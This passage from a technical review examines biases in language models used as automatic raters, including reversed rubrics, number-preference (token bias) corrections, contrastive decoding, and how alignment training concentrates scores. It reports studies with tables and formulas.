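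Li and colleagues recommend unconventional prompts, such as descending rubrics or letter grades, and warn against random order. Their results only weakly support this advice. On BiGGen Bench, GPT-4o's rank correlation with human scores was 0.57 with the ordinary prompt. With the four changes of order or labels, it ranged from 0.56 to 0.59 and was highest for random order. They didn't repeat the ordinary prompt to see how many ratings would change even with the same wording.

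### Reversing the meaning of the numbers

A repeat run provides that baseline. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim and colleagues compared the repeat runs described earlier with a run that used a reversed rubric. Where the ordinary rubric defined 5 as excellent, the reversed one defined 1 as excellent, and the descriptions themselves stayed the same. To compare the results, they converted each reversed score $s$ back to the ordinary scale:

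$$\tilde{s} = (s_{\min} + s_{\max}) - s$$

On a scale from 1 to 5, a score $s$ from the reversed rubric converts to $6 - s$. A model that follows the descriptions gives an excellent text a 5 with the ordinary rubric and a 1 with the reversed one, which converts to 5. A model that answers 4 regardless of the descriptions gives a 4 both times, but the second 4 converts to 2.

The agreement between ordinary and reversed ratings is misleading without the repeat run, because ratings also vary between ordinary runs. The table shows six of the seven models on SummEval, a collection of 1,600 summaries. The last column is the drop in agreement from reversal beyond that ordinary variation, calculated before rounding.

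| Model | Same score on a repeat run | Same score after reversal | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.1% | 65.2% | 24.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 97.7% | 80.8% | 16.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.2% | 70.5% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 79.6% | 75.5% | 4.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.2% | 81.9% | 4.2 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 80.6% | 77.9% | 2.7 |

After reversal, about 81 percent of Gemma 4's ratings and 82 percent of GPT-5.4's stayed the same. Reversal caused most of Gemma's changes, because Gemma repeats its ratings almost perfectly when nothing is reversed. GPT-5.4 would have changed 14 percent of its ratings even without reversal. Qwen3.5 27B repeats its ratings less consistently than Gemma does, but reversal barely affects them.

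Reversal lowered agreement by more than 2 points in 30 of the 35 combinations of seven models and five text collections. The largest drop, 33 points, was Gemma's on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations that the models rated from 1 to 10. On SummEval, reversal affected six of the seven models least when they checked a summary's facts against the source text and most when they rated its coherence or relevance, which are harder to check against the text.

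These results show that the numbers influence ratings even when the rubric defines each one, but they don't show that a preference for particular numbers is the cause. A scale on which 1 is the best score is unusual, and a model might sometimes rate in the usual direction instead. Reversed ratings could also be noisier. Kim and colleagues tested for extra noise with GPT-4o-mini on part of SummEval. Two reversed runs agreed 87 percent of the time and two ordinary runs 90 percent, while an ordinary and a reversed run agreed only 65 percent of the time. Extra noise therefore explains little of the difference between ordinary and reversed ratings, at least for this model.

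One proposed remedy is to average an ordinary rating with one given on a reversed scale and converted back. This average agreed better with human ratings than a single ordinary rating did in 13 of 14 cases, though the rank correlation rose by at most 0.04. On three datasets where the task was to pick the better of two responses, accuracy rose in 17 of 21 cases.

However, averaging two ratings is usually better than using one, whatever their direction. Kim and colleagues therefore compared the mixed average with the average of two ordinary ratings and the average of two reversed ones. The mixed average did not clearly beat both in any of 20 cases. On RewardBench, a collection of response pairs, Gemma's mixed average was 2.8 percentage points more accurate than two ordinary ratings but only 0.2 points more accurate than two reversed ones. Averaging both directions means a researcher doesn't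 have to choose one, but there is little evidence that it cancels a bias.

### Small average errors across 120 designs

*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) presents the best evidence that these concerns are overstated. Vaugrante and Hagendorff combined ten recent models, four scales and three prompts into 120 designs. They used each design to rate 501 sentences for sentiment and 521 for toxicity. Ten people had rated each sentence in the sentiment set, and 15 had rated each in the toxicity set, on scales from 1 to 7. The models used scales of 1 to 7, −3 to 3, 0 to 1 and 0 to 100, and Vaugrante and Hagendorff converted all ratings to the human scale.

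Each design's bias is the average of the model's rating minus the human rating, so overestimates and underestimates cancel. The size of the bias averaged 0.07 points for sentiment and 0.16 for toxicity, or 0.11 overall. Only 7 percent of the designs had a bias of more than 0.3 points in either direction. A researcher who wanted only the average sentiment of such sentences could have used almost any of these designs.

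The scale from −3 to 3 produced the largest errors. Changing only the scale moved the bias by up to 0.93 points, but by at most 0.29 points when this scale was excluded. Its toxicity ratings were 0.31 points too high on average, in line with the results for signed scales in the 16-scale experiment. The average size of the bias for toxicity fell from 0.21 points with the shortest prompt to 0.12 with the longest, but only the shortest prompt was zero-shot, because the others included scored examples.

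Individual ratings can be inaccurate even when the bias is small, because positive and negative errors cancel. The average error per sentence, which ignores the direction of errors, was 0.37 points for sentiment and 0.61 for toxicity. TextBlob, a simple rule-based program, had a bias of only 0.02 for sentiment, smaller than the models' average, but its average error was 1.46 points. If the human scores were evenly spread from 1 to 7, answering 4 every time would give a bias of zero and an average error of 1.5.

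The bias also doesn't show the shape of the distribution, since heaps on both sides of the mean can cancel out. The average error is more informative because it limits how severe the heaping can be. If human scores were evenly spread, a rater who always chose the nearest of 1, 4 and 7 would be off by 0.75 points on average. The models' sentiment ratings on the 1-to-7 scale were off by 0.41, which makes such crude heaping unlikely. Their toxicity ratings were off by 0.61, so it is harder to rule out there.

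The two finer scales had smaller average errors, but rounding could explain most of the difference. For sentiment, the average error was 0.33 on the scale from 0 to 100. If these errors are normally distributed, rounding the ratings to whole points from 1 to 7 would raise the average error to about 0.40, close to the observed 0.41.

The test sentences were probably easier to rate than most real texts. xAI's Grok 4.1 wrote them at graded levels, and the examples in its instructions for toxicity ranged from a remark about the night sky to open hate speech. Models can separate such levels more easily than, say, degrees of grandstanding in committee hearings. The study is also a weak test of whether models avoid the top of the scale, because Vaugrante and Hagendorff removed the most toxic sentences to protect the human raters, and no remaining sentence had an average human score of 7.

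In a separate task, the same models judged whether answers to 600 difficult questions were correct. Accuracy was 96.6 percent with the shortest prompt and 96.0 percent with the longest. But the share of errors that came from accepting wrong answers fell from 81 percent with the shortest prompt to 52 percent with the longest. The detailed wording had made the judges stricter, which can't be seen from accuracy alone.

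### How much depends on the choice of model

The sizes of the effects only partly support Vaugrante and Hagendorff's claim that the choice of model is the dominant source of variation. The table shows how far the bias moved on average, in points on the 1-to-7 scale, when one choice changed and the others stayed the same.

| Choice changed | Sentiment | Toxicity | Toxicity without the −3 to 3 scale |
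|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Prompt | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Model | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The model mattered most for sentiment, but for toxicity it mattered most only with the signed scale excluded. Vaugrante and Hagendorff also report that the direction of the bias reversed in 83 percent of cases when the model changed and in 38 to 53 percent when the prompt or scale changed. These percentages evidently count groups of designs that contain at least one reversal. The 83 percent can't be a share of pairs, because ten models form 45 pairs and at most 25 of them can have biases in opposite directions. A group of ten models has many more chances to contain a reversal than a group of three prompts or four scales, so the comparison exaggerates the role of the model.

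The best model changed with the prompt and scale. Across the 12 combinations, five models ranked first at least once for sentiment, and six did for toxicity. GLM-5.3 ranked first for toxicity in four combinations and ninth in two. Averaging the ratings of three different models reduced the bias by 28 percent for sentiment and 19 percent for toxicity when the prompt and scale stayed the same, and by 37 percent for sentiment and 35 percent for toxicity when they could also vary.

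*Change the Number, Change the Answer* seems to contradict the idea that the model is important. In its analysis, the model explained only 2.6 percent of the variation in how far scores moved between scales, while the design of the scale explained 40.3 percent and the quality being rated explained 29.7 percent. The model also explained only 1.3 percent of the variation in how many texts changed category.

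The two studies measure different things. Suppose the average rating that model $m$ gives on scale $s$, after conversion to a common range, is

$$y_{ms} = \mu + a_m + b_s + c_{ms}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_m$ is the model's general tendency to rate high or low, $b_s$ is the effect of the scale on all models, and $c_{ms}$ is any extra effect of that scale on that model. When the same model switches from scale $s$ to scale $t$, its average rating changes by

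$$y_{mt} - y_{ms} = (b_t - b_s) + (c_{mt} - c_{ms})$$

The model's general tendency, $a_m$, no longer appears. If one model averages 0.3 on the first scale and 0.4 on the second, and another averages 0.6 and 0.7, switching models changes the ratings by 0.3, but changing the scale affects both models equally. Vaugrante and Hagendorff's comparison of models includes $a_m$, while the 2.6 percent reflects only differences in how strongly the models react to a new scale.

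Even for scale sensitivity, the 2.6 percent figure is specific to this experiment, which tested five models released in 2026 and used scales and qualities so different that they accounted for most of the variation. The 17 judges in the narrow-range experiments included older and smaller models, and they differed far more in how strongly a new scale affected their ratings.

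## Tests of whether models prefer certain numbers whatever the text

Experiments with scales and wording show that ratings depend on more than the text, but they don't show whether models prefer certain numbers whatever the text. A more direct test is to ask a model for a rating without giving it any text. If it still favors one number, the preference can't come from the text, and subtracting it should improve the model's ratings of real texts.

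The argument treats the logit of each number $y$ for a text $x$ as a sum:

$$z_y(x) = s_y(x) + b_y$$

Here $s_y(x)$ reflects how well the number suits the text, and $b_y$ is the token bias, which is the same for every text. If the input contains nothing to rate, $s_y$ should be about equal for all numbers, so any differences between the logits estimate $b_y$. If ratings have this token bias, a model should overuse in its ratings the same numbers it favors when it has nothing to rate.

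### Empty inputs

Researchers first used this method on word labels. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues called it contextual calibration in *Calibrate Before Use* (2021). In one test, they gave OpenAI's GPT-3 one positive and one negative example, then had it label the sentiment of a new text. When the new text was just "N/A", the model gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8 percent instead of 50.

The correction divides each label's probability for a real text by its probability for the empty input. A text with a 60 percent probability of "Positive" then counts as slightly negative, because 0.60/0.618 is less than 0.40/0.382. With no worked examples in the prompt, the correction raised GPT-3's accuracy at sorting news articles into four topics from 43.9 to 73.9 percent, but accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another stayed at 57.8 percent.

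Zhao and colleagues attribute part of the distortion to common-token bias, a preference for answers that occur often in a model's training text. In a task with 14 equally frequent topics, GPT-3 chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist". How often the model chose a topic correlated at 0.67 with how often the topic's name appeared on the web.

Multiple-choice questions allow a cleaner test than ratings, because the answers can be moved around among the letters. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) did this in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* to estimate models' preferences for the letters A to D. The numbers on a rating scale can't be shuffled this way because their order is fixed. The closest equivalent is to reverse the rubric so that 1 is the best score.

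An empty input such as "N/A" isn't always neutral. It contains no insults, so it deserves the lowest rating on a toxicity scale. A researcher who mistook that rating for token bias and corrected for it would push the ratings of real comments too high. Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Batch Calibration*, describe a similar problem with pairs of sentences. When "N/A" replaced both sentences, Google's PaLM 2 was biased toward the answer that one followed from the other, probably because the two were identical.

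Zhou and colleagues instead average the model's probabilities over a batch of real texts and subtract that average. This avoids using an empty input but treats any real imbalance in the batch as bias. If 80 percent of the ads in a batch were attacks, the correction would lower the probability of high ratings even if those ratings were right.

A model's preference can also depend on the kind of text it reads. In *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023) had the open model GPT-J label tweets as "hate" or "neutral". Given random English words, the model favored neither label. Given random words from the tweets themselves, it gave "hate" a probability of 95 percent, although the two labels were almost equally common in the collection. (Words from hateful tweets are also some evidence of hate, so this isn't purely a preference for the label.)

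Correcting with "N/A" made the labels less accurate. Without worked examples, GPT-J's average macro-F1 on three collections of tweets fell from 56.0 to 30.9, and GPT-3's fell from 51.5 to 36.2. When Fei and colleagues used random words from the tweets instead, the two models' scores rose to 65.9 and 61.4.

### Asking for random numbers

In *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn measured number preferences by asking models for random numbers. They had ChatGPT write 100 versions of the request, kept the ten whose wording was most predictable to a language model, and averaged each permitted number's probability across them. In a variant, they put the rating task's instructions before the request.

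The average, $P_{\text{random}}(y)$, gives a correction for each number:

$$B(y) = \log U(y) - \log P_{\text{random}}(y)$$

$U(y)$ is the probability that each number would have in a uniformly random choice, so $B(y)$ is negative for numbers the model favors. When the model rates a real text, the method adds $\lambda B(y)$ to each number's logit, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction.

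If a model rates a text from 1 to 3 and $\lambda$ is 1, the correction amounts to dividing each rating's probability by its random-number probability and rescaling the results to sum to 1.

| Number | Random-number probability | Rating probability | Ratio | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.167 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.333 |

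The most likely rating falls from 3 to 2, and the probability-weighted score from 2.5 to 2.17. With a $\lambda$ of 0.5, the most likely rating would still be 3, and the weighted score would be 2.33.

If a request for a random number measured token bias exactly, the right value of $\lambda$ would always be 1. Asato and colleagues chose $\lambda$ by trying values from 0.1 to 1 on texts with human scores. When they allowed values up to 10, the results for some models improved, but with the task instructions included, the average rank correlation for summaries fell from 0.38 to 0.31. The values that worked best on the tuning texts were often not the best for the other texts.

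### Results on four tasks

The five models were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 14B, Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B and Prometheus 2 7B, a model trained for evaluation. All gave zero-shot ratings, which Asato and colleagues turned into probability-weighted scores. The table shows the average rank correlation with human scores.

| Quality rated | No correction | Empty input | Random numbers | Random numbers, with task instructions |
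|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness of chatbot replies | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Coherence of summaries | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Similarity of two sentences | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Relatedness of two sentences | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.62 |

Random numbers with task instructions did best on two tasks, and empty inputs did best on the other two. Distance errors improved more than rank agreement, which makes sense because the method applies the same correction to every text. On a scale with only two numbers, it could not change the order of the texts. With random numbers and task instructions, the average squared error fell from 2.15 to 1.02 for summaries and from 2.86 to 1.21 for relatedness, but only from 1.75 to 1.69 for helpfulness.

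A few models account for much of the improvement. For sentence similarity, Llama's rank correlation rose from 0.07 to 0.47 with task instructions, while the average of the other four models rose only from 0.75 to 0.78. Llama's initial correlation is so low that its probabilities may have had a more basic problem than a preference for certain numbers. For relatedness, Llama and Gemma improved considerably, but the other three models' correlations changed by at most 0.002.

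### An overused number that the models rarely chose at random

The helpfulness ratings are the clearest evidence that token bias isn't the only cause. They come from HelpSteer2, a collection of chatbot replies that people rated from 0 to 4. The higher the score, the more often people gave it, but four of the five models gave most of the replies a 3.

When asked for a random number, the models gave 3 a low probability, so token bias is unlikely to have caused this concentration of ratings at 3. Because that probability was low, the correction made a rating of 3 even more likely. The average mismatch between the models' probabilities and the human scores, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, rose from 6.98 to about 7.5. For sentence similarity, the divergence fell from 6.44 to about 1.8.

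Asato and colleagues blame the models' limited ability, and the low rank correlations suggest that the models judged helpfulness poorly. But poor judgment alone doesn't explain why the ratings clustered at 3 rather than at 2 or 4.

The wording of the prompt may explain it better. The prompt reserved a 4 for replies that address the request "perfectly and comprehensively" and described a 3 as a successful reply that "could be slightly more comprehensive". The description of a 3 fits almost any decent reply. GPT-5-mini likewise gave few open-ended replies the maximum score when its prompt reserved that score for perfect answers. Asato and colleagues used only one wording for the helpfulness ratings, so this explanation is untested.

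The correction would have been questionable here even with a perfect measure of token bias, because it assumes that all scores are equally likely before the model reads the reply. Most of the replies were helpful, so a rater who expected this could reasonably lean toward high scores. Distribution calibration, a related method, uses the distribution of human scores instead of a uniform one. Including the task instructions makes the problem worse if the model's random numbers reflect which scores it predicts will be common.

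### What a request for a random number measures

There are signs that random numbers are a poor measure of token bias, which would make the HelpSteer2 result weaker evidence against it. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, computed the probability of every permitted answer to requests for a random number, for 18 families of open models. Instruction-tuned models were most likely to answer 3 on a range from 1 to 5 in 30 of 33 combinations of model and prompt format, and 7 on a range from 1 to 10 in 28 of 33. They almost never gave the lowest or highest number. On a range from 1 to 100, they also avoided multiples of 10.

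People asked for a number between 0 and 9 also favor 7. In the pooled data that Ansari cites from Kubovy and Psotka, 28 percent of 1,770 people chose it. Kubovy and Psotka suggest that people look for a number that seems spontaneous, which rules out the ends of the range. A model that has learned this habit would avoid the ends when asked for a random number, but this explanation gives no reason to expect the same in ratings. Models often use the ends when rating, as Llama-3.3-70B did with the campaign ads and GPT-5-mini with its own answers.

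Asato and colleagues found nearly the opposite pattern in random numbers. Llama and Prometheus favored the highest numbers, Gemma favored both the lowest and the highest, and Qwen and Mistral tended to choose 1. The preferences also changed considerably when the task instructions came first.

The conflict may come partly from how the researchers calculated the probabilities. Ansari counted only answers in which the model gave a number and then stopped, and measured the total probability of such answers. For one Mistral model with one prompt format, it was below 1 in 10,000. Asato and colleagues rescaled the probabilities of the permitted numbers to sum to 1. If a model is very unlikely to answer with a number, the rescaled probabilities describe answers it would almost never give.

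GPT-4o, like small open models, strongly prefers certain numbers when asked to pick one at random. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked it for a random number 200 times per range. It chose 7 in 97 percent of calls when the range was 1 to 10, and 42 in 78 percent when the range was 1 to 100. When they told it not to pick 42, it chose 37 in 52 percent of calls.

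Jang and colleagues conclude that the concentration doesn't depend on particular words or numbers. The switch to 37 is weak evidence for this, because if 37 had originally been the second choice, with a probability of about 11 percent, just removing 42 would have raised that probability to about 50 percent. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) suggests instead that models favor 42 because it is common in their training data, which would be a case of common-token bias.

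In another, more convincing test, Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose A 70 percent of the time and B 30 percent, and it chose A every time. When they swapped the percentages, it switched to B. The model therefore chose whichever letter the instructions made more likely, not one it always preferred.

### The same scale with shifted numbers

Researchers can also look for token bias while the model rates real texts. In *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Fujinuma (2025) had Llama and Qwen models rate the coherence of summaries on scales of 0 to 4, 1 to 5, 2 to 6 and 3 to 7. Each scale has five points, so a model that rates only by position on the scale should raise every rating by one when the scale starts one higher. If it prefers a particular digit, it should keep using that digit even when the digit's position changes.

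On the scale from 2 to 6, the 3B and 8B Llama models mostly answered 4, the midpoint, while the 3B and 7B Qwen models mostly answered 2, the lowest score. Fujinuma also found that the 3B and 7B Qwen models gave 2 the highest logit on the scale from 0 to 4, although the most common human score was 3. Since 2 is the lowest score on one scale and the midpoint of the other, a preference for the token "2" explains both results more easily than a preference for a position on the scale.

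This evidence rests mainly on the 7B model. About 98 percent of the 3B model's outputs contained no valid rating, and Fujinuma recorded invalid outputs as the lowest score, which is 2 on the scale from 2 to 6. The 7B model produced no invalid outputs. In the 14B model, the preference for 2 was weaker but still present.

### Subtracting a smaller model's preferences

Because models from the same family tended to favor the same numbers, Fujinuma tried to cancel the preference with contrastive decoding. A large model and a smaller one from the same family read the same prompt and text, and the method then scores each possible rating by

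$$\log p_{\text{large}}(y) - \lambda \log p_{\text{small}}(y)$$

This correction has the same form as the random-number correction, but the probabilities it subtracts come from a model rating the actual text. Suppose the large model gives the ratings 2, 3 and 4 probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the small model gives them 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. With a $\lambda$ of 0.5, the corrected probabilities are 0.33, 0.49 and 0.17, so the most likely rating moves from 2 to 3.

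The table shows the rank correlations with human ratings of coherence.

| Scale | Llama 8B alone | Llama 8B minus 1B | Qwen 14B alone | Qwen 14B minus 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 0.384 | 0.363 | 0.452 | 0.458 |
| 1 to 5 | 0.309 | 0.390 | 0.468 | 0.470 |
| 2 to 6 | 0.257 | 0.337 | 0.313 | 0.426 |
| 3 to 7 | 0.426 | 0.408 | 0.336 | 0.398 |
| Average | 0.344 | 0.375 | 0.392 | 0.438 |

The method helped most on scales where the large model had done poorly alone. It slightly reduced Llama's rank correlation on the two scales where Llama had done best. Fujinuma reports average relative improvements of 6.7 percent for Llama and 11.7 percent for Qwen. The averages in the table match the Qwen figure but give 9 percent for Llama. When the 3B Llama model replaced the 1B model as the helper, the improvement was only about 1 percent.

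The method seems to work best when the helper is a poor judge. The ratings of the 1B Llama model and the 3B Qwen model barely correlated with the human ratings, so subtracting their probabilities removed little of the large model's correct judgment. A better helper shares some of the large model's correct judgments as well as its preference for certain numbers, so subtraction removes some of both. When Fujinuma used the 7B Qwen model as the helper for the 14B model, the rank correlation on the scale from 1 to 5 fell from 0.47 to 0.28.

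Contrastive decoding also failed for some other combinations of model and quality. For ratings of relevance, subtracting the 3B model from the 7B Qwen model lowered the average rank correlation from 0.37 to 0.30. On the scale from 2 to 6, the correlation fell from 0.40 to 0.13. On the chatbot responses in BiGGen Bench, the average correlation rose by only 0.003 for Llama and 0.017 for Qwen.

The improvements are consistent with token bias, but breaking ties between identical ratings can improve rank agreement whatever caused the ties. Fujinuma also paired models only with smaller ones from the same family, so it is unclear whether a helper model that favored different numbers would have worked as well. Fujinuma used human ratings to tune the strength of the subtraction separately for each scale.

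Neither Fujinuma nor Asato and colleagues tested their corrections on a model with more than 14 billion parameters. The Qwen models' preference for 2 weakened as model size increased from 3 to 14 billion parameters, so much larger models may have less token bias to remove.

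## Where the preference for certain numbers comes from in training

A language model could acquire a preference for certain numbers while learning to predict a huge collection of text, which produces a base model, or during the alignment training that turns the base model into an assistant. If the preference comes from the text, the base model should already overuse the numbers that are common there. If it comes from alignment training, it should be stronger in the assistant than in the base model.

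### How often numbers occur in text

Round numbers are far more common in text than their neighbors. Licht and colleagues report that "25 percent" occurs about 5 million times in Dolma, a public collection of training text, compared with about 1 million times for "24 percent" or "26 percent". This fits their observation that language models tend to choose multiples of 5 and 10 on scales from 0 to 100.

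How often a number occurs in the training text also affects how well a model calculates with it. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) gave multiplication problems to GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and counted how often each number occurred in its training text. With two worked examples in the prompt, GPT-J solved 36 percent of the problems overall. Its accuracy was 78 percentage points higher for the most frequent tenth of the numbers than for the least frequent tenth. Licht and colleagues cite this work in support of token bias, but it measures accuracy, and a model can be better at multiplying by 24 than by 23 without favoring 24 as a rating.

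Frequency is a poor explanation for ratings that pile up at 8 on a scale from 0 to 9, because 8 isn't a round number and small digits are more common in text. Shao, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Benford's Curse*, found that the digits in another public collection closely follow Benford's law, which gives the probability that a number begins with the digit $d$:

$$P(d) = \log_{10}\left(1 + \frac{1}{d}\right)$$

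Under Benford's law, the first digit of a number is 1 about 30 percent of the time and 8 about 5 percent of the time. Shao and colleagues gave six models numerical problems whose correct answers contained every digit equally often. Mistral 7B often used the digit 1 more than 12 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent in the correct answers, and it used 8 and 9 too rarely. If the overall frequency of digits determined ratings, ratings would cluster at 1.

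However, overall frequency may be the wrong thing to count. The number 8 could be rare in general but common in reviews that give a score out of 10, and a prompt that ends in "Score:" looks more like such a review than an arithmetic problem. None of these studies counted numbers in such reviews, so the training text may still be a source of the preference for 8.

How often assistant models choose round numbers depends on the request. They avoid multiples of 10 when asked for a random number from 1 to 100, but often choose them when they rate texts. The base models that Ansari tested chose multiples of 10 about as often as chance would predict when asked for a random number.

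### Ratings before and after alignment training

Sato and colleagues tested the role of alignment training by comparing the base and assistant versions of Gemma 7B, Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. Each model used a scale from 0 to 9 to rate translations for seven language pairs, grammar corrections from three collections (one English and two Japanese) and the difficulty of words in nine languages.

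The base models' scores had varied distributions, while the assistants' scores clustered around 8 on many of the collections, even where the human scores did not. The most extreme change was in Gemma's ratings of English–German translations, whose kurtosis rose from 0.27 to 128 and whose correlation with the human scores fell from 0.33 to 0.08. Sato and colleagues conclude that alignment training causes the clustering.

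The table counts the comparisons between a base model and its assistant version in which each measure rose.

| Task | Comparisons | Kurtosis rose | Correlation with human scores rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translations | 28 | 15 | 24 |
| Grammar corrections | 12 | 12 | 8 |
| Word difficulty | 36 | 30 | 33 |

The assistant versions were usually better raters than the base models, even though their ratings heaped on certain numbers. For translations, all four exceptions were Gemma's, on the four language pairs where its assistant version's ratings had the highest kurtosis.

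Sato and colleagues also report a correlation of −0.60 between kurtosis and accuracy for both translations and grammar corrections. For translations, the published figures for the assistants still give −0.58 when Gemma's extreme result is left out. On every language pair, Gemma and Mistral had higher kurtosis and lower accuracy than Llama and Qwen. These results don't establish that heaping lowers accuracy. Heaping may have made Gemma's and Mistral's ratings less accurate, or the two models may have judged translations poorly and therefore had little basis for varying their scores.

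### Other explanations for the change

For translations, kurtosis rose in all seven comparisons for Gemma and in five for Mistral, but in only two for Llama and one for Qwen. Where it fell, the ratings could have clustered around two numbers rather than clustering less. Either way, kurtosis can't support the conclusion for Llama and Qwen on most language pairs.

Averaging may also have hidden number preferences in the base models, since each score was the average of up to ten answers. If a model draws its answers from the same distribution for every text, and single answers have a kurtosis of $K$, then averages of $n$ answers have a kurtosis of $K/n$. Suppose a base model ignores the text and answers 2 half the time and 8 half the time. Its single answers have a kurtosis of −2, but its averages of ten answers form a single peak around 5 with a kurtosis of −0.2, so its preference for 2 and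 8 is no longer visible. If an assistant answers 8 all ten times, the average is still 8, so its preference remains visible.

The base models' kurtosis was between −1 and 1 in 24 of the 28 translation comparisons, as noisy answers would produce. Part of the change after alignment training may therefore come from steadier answers rather than a new preferred number. Comparing the distributions of single answers would help separate the two effects.

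Sato and colleagues acknowledge that base models may look unbiased because they follow instructions poorly and answer at random. This explanation is plausible for Mistral's base model, whose ratings barely correlated with the human scores on the three grammar collections (0.03, −0.01 and 0.03). It is less plausible for Qwen's base model, which rated the two Japanese collections about as accurately as Qwen's assistant model did.

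| Qwen's ratings of Japanese corrections | Kurtosis, base | Kurtosis, assistant | Correlation, base | Correlation, assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUTEC | 0.59 | 3.27 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| TECJL | 1.11 | 2.54 | 0.56 | 0.57 |

These are better evidence than Gemma's extreme figures that alignment training has an effect, although the effect is much smaller and could still be partly due to steadier answers.

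The heaping was weaker for translations from Nepali and Sinhala than for most other language pairs. Sato and colleagues suggest this is because alignment data contain less text in these languages. But machine translation also tends to be better between languages with plenty of training text, so more of the translations in the other pairs may deserve a high score.

### Temperature, calibration and a different range

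Sato and colleagues tried three remedies on the assistant models, using the English–German translations and the English grammar corrections. Raising the temperature from 0.4 to as much as 1.3 reduced the kurtosis, especially for the models with the most heaping, but a higher temperature adds no information about the text. Accuracy was highest at the models' default temperatures, which are 1.0 for Gemma and 0.7 for the other three.

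Distribution calibration instead gives less weight to answers that the model uses too often. It estimates how often the model gives each score, $p(y)$, from 1,000 sampled answers, and how often people give it, $q(y)$, from a smooth curve fitted to human scores. The final score is a weighted average of the sampled answers $y_i$:

$$\hat{y} = \frac{\sum_i w_i y_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{q(y_i)}{p(y_i)}$$

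Suppose a model gives an 8 in 60 percent of its answers and a 6 in 10 percent, while people give each of these scores 20 percent of the time. An 8 has a weight of 1/3 and a 6 a weight of 2. If a text receives nine 8s and one 6, weighting lowers its average from 7.8 to 7.2. If it receives ten 8s, its average stays at 8, so the method can't distinguish between texts that always get the same answer.

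On the English–German translations, calibration reduced the kurtosis for all four models, including from 128 to 48 for Gemma. The correlation with human scores rose from 0.35 to 0.38 for Llama and barely changed for Qwen. It fell slightly for Gemma and from 0.20 to 0.15 for Mistral.

The remaining remedy was to change the range of the scale in the prompt. The next table compares this change with calibration on the English grammar corrections. Each cell gives the kurtosis, followed by the correlation with human scores.

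| Model | 0 to 9 | 0 to 9, calibrated | 1 to 5 | 1 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 1.03; 0.43 | 2.09; 0.43 | −0.58; 0.45 | 5.38; 0.44 |
| Mistral | 8.49; 0.25 | 0.11; 0.30 | 1.95; 0.33 | 12.09; 0.33 |
| Llama | 3.51; 0.18 | 0.99; 0.02 | 0.73; 0.25 | 2.24; 0.18 |
| Qwen | 2.20; 0.37 | 8.16; 0.35 | 2.13; 0.35 | 4.63; 0.30 |

Sato and colleagues think changing the scale's range is the most promising of the three remedies, but they call it heuristic and specific to the task. The 1-to-5 scale worked best for the grammar corrections, where it lowered the kurtosis for every model and raised the correlation with human scores for all but Qwen. For the translations, Gemma did best on the 1-to-100 scale, but its correlation with human scores was only 0.14.

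Less heaping did not reliably make the ratings more accurate. Mistral's correlation rose from 0.25 to 0.33 on both alternative scales, although its kurtosis fell on one and rose on the other. Calibration reduced Llama's kurtosis by more than two thirds and left its ratings almost unrelated to the human scores. It is therefore risky to follow Sato and colleagues' suggestion of using kurtosis to choose a model when no human scores are available.

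### Why alignment training can narrow a model's answers

Research on other kinds of output offers a reason to expect heaping after alignment training. In instruction tuning, a model learns from example answers. In preference tuning, it learns from people's or models' choices between answers. A common form of preference tuning raises the expected reward, $r(y)$, which is a score for how much raters like answer $y$, and subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model, $\pi_0$. The best solution to this trade-off is

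$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give answers A and B, and 60 percent of raters prefer A. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward for A is higher by $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. With a $\beta$ of 1, the tuned model would give A 60 percent of the time, in line with the raters. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, it would give A 98 percent of the time. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) reports a $\beta$ of 0.1 for Zephyr, a tuned version of Mistral 7B, so the second case is realistic.

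Researchers disagree about which part of this method causes the loss of variety. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) attributes it to the penalty, which makes the majority's preferred answer far more common than the majority's share justifies. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to the pursuit of reward and argues that the penalty only counteracts this effect. The formula fits both accounts. With no penalty, the model would always give the answer with the highest reward, and with a weak penalty, it can still exaggerate a small majority.

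Instruction tuning also reduces variety. *The Alignment Tax* sampled ten answers per question from three versions of Mistral 7B and grouped similar answers. The average number of groups fell from 9.28 in the base model to 8.63 after instruction tuning and to 8.01 after preference tuning.

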